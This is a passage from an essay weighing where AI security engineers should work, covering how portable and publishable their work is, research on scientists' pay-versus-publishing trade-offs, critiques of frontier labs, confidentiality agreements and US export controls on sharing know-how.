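With equal weights, portable work does more good even though a third of the outsiders are harmful. With the heavier weight, it does a lot of damage, although less if the harmful organisations would have developed the method anyway.

The last row shows why relying on the employer's percentage share can be misleading. Moving from a good employer to a harmful one makes the outcome 2 units worse whether 20% or 80% of the work is portable. Publishing can offset some of the harm of working for a bad employer, but the engineer would still have done better to work elsewhere.

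### Replacements, departing staff and permission to publish

The figures include the engineer's full effect, but most employers would otherwise have hired somebody else. If the next candidate would have done 70% as well, the engineer adds only 30% of each figure. The harm an engineer adds shrinks in the same way, so turning down a job at a harmful lab achieves little if an equally good replacement is available.

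Good security people are hard to replace. 80,000 Hours reports a shortage across AI security, with the greatest demand in infrastructure, verification and hardware. In 2022 DasSarma thought Anthropic could easily take on another four or five people doing her kind of work. An engineer may make the biggest difference as the first security specialist at a small safety group, which often would otherwise have nobody in that role. But a small group usually has less worth stealing than a frontier lab, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in this young field may build things that hardly anyone uses.

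Bespoke work doesn't stay with one employer for ever either, because the people who did it leave. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists things top researchers bring with them that aren't in papers or code, such as judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. A security engineer similarly remembers which exceptions researchers demanded and which alarms everyone ignored.

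Most of this know-how seems to move between a few rich companies. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the research firm Zeki showing that 25% of people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Contracts can delay the transfer. DeepMind has made some departing staff stay out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). California doesn't enforce most noncompete clauses, so they matter more in London, where DeepMind is based. An engineer who chooses an employer carefully will also train colleagues there, who will choose for themselves where to work next.

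Even portable work may never reach other organisations if the employer won't release it. Suppose 80% of an engineer's work is portable, but the employer releases only a quarter of that. The other organisations gain 0.6 units, the same as they would from work that was 20% portable and fully published, and the employer's share goes back up to 63%.

Security findings can be especially hard to release. DeepMind has blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems because it didn't want to appear hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which relies on the Financial Times. Someone who takes a job to publish research should ask who can block a paper, how long they can delay it and how often they have done so, rather than rely on a vague promise that the company supports open research.

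### Five kinds of post

| Post | How portable the work usually is | Who decides what to publish | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team at a lab | Least, since much of it fits the lab's own systems | The lab | The lab |
| Outside firm serving several labs | Partly, since the firm adapts similar designs for each client | The firm and its clients | Clients who can pay |
| Standards group | Most | The group, within limits set by its sources | Organisations with the staff to carry out the standard |
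| Government institute | Varies | Officials and ministers | The government, and labs that work with it |
| University | High for ideas, lower for finished systems | Mostly the researcher | Anyone who reads the work and can use it |

A lab's security team suits an engineer who trusts that lab and worries about everyone else. The engineer works on the systems that thieves most want to steal from, and 80,000 Hours says frontier companies pay a lot. But the engineer has little say if the lab changes its policies or keeps a useful design to itself.

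An outside firm, such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), spreads know-how more selectively. Its engineers see what goes wrong at one client and avoid the same mistake at the next, without publishing anything, and the firm can turn down clients. However, its confidentiality agreements limit what it can pass on, small safety groups may not be able to afford it, and a spy who broke into the firm might learn about several labs' defences.

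Standards groups have the widest potential reach, but they depend on others to adopt their work. The SL5 Standard came from a team that has since become harder to classify. MATS describes Thiergart as the chief executive and founder of Security Level 5, an "AI Security Tech Lab", and 80,000 Hours gives SL5 as an example of a for-profit company or startup that works directly with frontier labs. Working with labs may help the team learn what works in practice. But an applicant should ask whether future versions of the standard will remain free, and whether the group plans to sell services to the labs it sets standards for.

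Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can offer access to secrets that no university will see. They also pay less than companies, and a policy change can abruptly alter how much their staff may publish. Zvi's *AI #172* reports that in June 2026 the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. That order would have changed the job for anyone who had joined CAISI to inform the public.

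University researchers usually have the most freedom to publish, but they rarely get to test a design on a frontier lab's systems. Still, an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 75% of 254 people with AI doctorates from American universities would consider an academic job.

The pay gap between industry and academia makes this an expensive choice for some. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, using publication records and US census data on employment. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Few security engineers would face a difference that large, and 80,000 Hours says even non-profits and small companies can match ordinary security salaries. An engineer who wants to work on portable methods may therefore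 not have to take a big pay cut.

### How much do researchers value publishing?

If researchers care about publishing, a lab that forbids it should have to pay them more or lose some of them. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested this on biologists who had just finished looking for jobs. Most were in their thirties and finishing temporary research posts. Sixty-six of the biologists had received more than one research offer, and together they had 166 offers.

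Stern compared the job offers that each scientist received and found that jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than jobs that didn't. A biologist with a $60,000 offer from a firm that forbade publishing could expect roughly $45,000 from one that allowed it. Across the whole sample, the two kinds of job paid about the same, but that comparison can hide a trade-off between pay and freedom because the best scientists tend to attract offers with plenty of both.

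That result depends on very few jobs. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so at most about a dozen of the 123 offers in this part of the analysis forbade it. When Stern left out academic jobs, the gap became smaller and only marginally significant. We also can't tell from this comparison what would happen at an AI lab, where shares in the company may be worth far more than the salary.

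Later studies found that researchers differ widely in how much they value publishing. Roach and Sauermann's *A taste for science?* (2010) found that students who preferred industry cared less about open science and more about salary and access to resources. Sauermann and Roach's *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some wouldn't give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. A secretive employer can therefore fill many of its posts at no extra cost by attracting people who don't mind not publishing.

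An organisation that doesn't publish its methods may have more trouble hiring the best people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists about the lowest salary they would accept from firms with different publishing rules. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, though some scientists saw writing papers as a burden. Those who valued publishing did so for different reasons, including advancing science, improving their career prospects and winning funds for later work.

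These motives matter for security because a researcher who publishes to get a better job may neglect the work that small organisations most need. A clever new attack on an AI model makes a good conference paper, while two years of fixing bugs in a free access-control tool probably doesn't. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that among 150,000 computer scientists, papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to universities. Many of the people who publish the most may therefore soon work for employers who let them publish less. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry published fewer papers and took out more patents. A patent makes a method public but lets the owner stop others from using it.

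None of these studies covered security engineers, many of whom never expected to write papers. Losing the right to publish may bother them less than it bothers biologists, which would make it easier for labs to keep good methods private.

Google DeepMind offers a rough test of what happens when a lab tightens its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had begun vetting research papers more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab could hold back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. One scientist said that not being allowed to publish was a career killer, and ITdaily says the rules led some researchers to leave.

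Zeki's data showed DeepMind doing worse in the competition for staff by August 2026, and Zeki's researchers thought DeepMind's publication rules might have weakened one of its main attractions. But DeepMind had other problems. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, partly because of low morale, and that employees had been protesting against the company.

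Where people went also makes it doubtful that publishing rules were the main reason they left. OpenAI, which hired 14% of them, has lost at least one researcher over similar complaints. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and told colleagues that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI, according to The American Bazaar. Stricter publishing rules probably led some good people to leave DeepMind, but nobody has separated their effect from that of money, computing power and a late product.

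### Should careful people work at the labs?

In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked DasSarma whether a typical engineer at OpenAI or DeepMind made an AI catastrophe more or less likely. She called the question really hard, but guessed less likely. Her argument for joining the labs was that if careful people refuse to work anywhere that makes AI more capable, the only people left will be those who want to push ahead as fast as possible. She called this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its most energetic molecules escape. She also thought it was better to concentrate expertise in a few organisations that could agree on standards and talk to each other.

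In November 2026 a large group of critics attacked the idea that a careful person should feel comfortable at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers complained in particular that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

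By late November more than 1,000 people had signed, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. That variety makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint. But the signatories may have had different reasons for signing, and few can have seen the company from the inside.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of what he had said. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits,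 warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that another safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left Anthropic in February, saying that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a reasonable reply, which he gave to a different critic in October. He listed decisions that included delaying Mythos, filtering biological requests very aggressively and supporting California's SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that these decisions cost the company a lot, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

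DasSarma's argument is stronger against a general boycott than against one person leaving. If 30 people in a department of 100 are unusually careful and all of them resign, the department has no unusually careful people left. If only one resigns, their share falls from 30% to about 29%. So an individual's choice depends mostly on what they can do in the job. The argument also depends on careful employees having influence over decisions, and the accounts of Coxon and Sharma suggest that their influence was limited. A security engineer may have more influence than someone who can only write memos, because a lab can't easily copy its weights to a new server if the person who must approve the transfer refuses.

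An engineer's choice should also depend on which danger worries them most. Someone who mainly fears that a spy agency will steal a model has good reason to join Anthropic, even if they think its executives are reckless. The case for joining is much weaker for someone who mainly fears what Anthropic itself will build, because good security won't prevent that. That engineer could work on a published standard instead. Anthropic could still adopt the standard, but so could every other lab, and the engineer wouldn't spend most of each week on Anthropic's own systems.

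A plan to join and then resign if things go badly is harder to carry out than it sounds. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Others might have waited for the shares, then found another reason to stay. Engineers can protect themselves a little by writing down beforehand what would make them leave and by keeping enough savings to do it.

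The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that safety organisations hold back from criticising Anthropic for fear of losing future jobs or money from its wealthy leaders. This is hard to measure because people rarely disclose that they kept quiet. But the risk is a good reason for a standards group or university team to avoid depending on one lab for most of its funding, particularly if it may have to report that the lab's defences don't work.

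### What collaborators can tell each other

A lab will usually ask outside researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement before they work with its staff. A typical agreement defines what is confidential and how long it must stay so, and exempts information that was already public or that the recipient already knew or worked out independently.

The exception for independent work can be hard to use. Suppose a university researcher sees a lab's private design for protecting weights and publishes a similar design a year later. She may be unable to prove that she didn't copy it. She could reduce this risk by keeping dated notes of the ideas she had before the collaboration and by asking to see only what she needs. She should also ask for a clause that allows coordinated disclosure of any flaw she finds in widely used software, even if the lab would rather keep it secret.

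Agreements people sign when they leave a job can be a problem too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online summary of a critic's case against Anthropic, reports an allegation that the company put secrecy and non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and backed down only after people criticised OpenAI for something similar. A non-disparagement clause stops someone from criticising a former employer, so potential colleagues may never hear why the last head of security left. US law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't give the same protection to someone who tells a journalist.

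Labs also have to decide how much to trust collaborators. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that the most effective attacks are social. An attacker meets an employee at a party, befriends them and eventually gets into the building with a USB stick. The victim doesn't need much access, and attackers may prefer someone in operations to a wary senior engineer. She recommended background checks and small organisations partly for this reason.

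According to 80,000 Hours, AI security is a small, friendly field in which organisations write papers together and even share offices. That openness helps methods spread, but it also gives spies unusually many ways to get to know people who work at labs. An outside collaborator with an unprotected laptop may be an easier target than any employee.

Private vetting can catch only some of these problems. In the United States, an employer generally needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, which may contain little about someone who has mostly lived abroad. A government security clearance involves a much deeper investigation, but it normally requires US citizenship and a government sponsor. It also imposes lasting duties of secrecy, and people with access to the most sensitive material must submit some of their later writing for review. 80,000 Hours recommends being able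 to get a clearance because it keeps important options open, but holding one may limit someone whose main aim is to publish. Regardless of vetting, labs should give collaborators only the access they need, since even an honest person can have an infected computer.

American export rules add another complication because they cover know-how as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains controlled, unpublished technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the rules treat the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Letting the colleague read about the technology on a screen can also count. US permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum by the US don't count as foreign for this purpose.

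Export control rules mostly don't apply to published information. If anyone can read a design on a website or hear about it at an open conference, an engineer can discuss it with a foreign colleague without a licence. A few kinds of encryption software still need extra steps after publication. University research gets similar treatment if the researchers are free to publish the results. A team can let a company check a paper for the company's secrets, but may lose the exemption if it gives the company the power to block the results.

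Unpublished methods don't always need a licence either, depending on the technology and the colleague's country. Engineers can share much ordinary security know-how with people from most countries. Encryption and the technology for developing intrusion tools face tighter controls, but the rules on intrusion tools make exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, so that defenders in different countries can warn each other quickly. US companies can also share much of their encryption know-how with their own foreign employees, but that permission may not cover a visiting student from a university.

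Two engineers from different countries can freely discuss anything in the SL5 Standard, but they might need an export licence to discuss the more useful tacit knowledge it leaves out. The simplest solution is often to publish more of that knowledge, as long as it wouldn't help a thief. Otherwise, they should speak to an export lawyer before the project starts.

The rules can also change suddenly. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes how the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after its release in June 2026. X-Risk Daily, a news digest, says the order covered the company's own foreign-born employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off the two affected models for every customer until the government let them return at the start of July. Export rules normally depend on citizenship and residence, not birthplace, so the digest may have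 described the order loosely. But a foreign engineer at an American lab could apparently lose access overnight to the system they were hired to protect. That risk gives such engineers an extra reason to keep some of their work in public projects, which they could continue from home.
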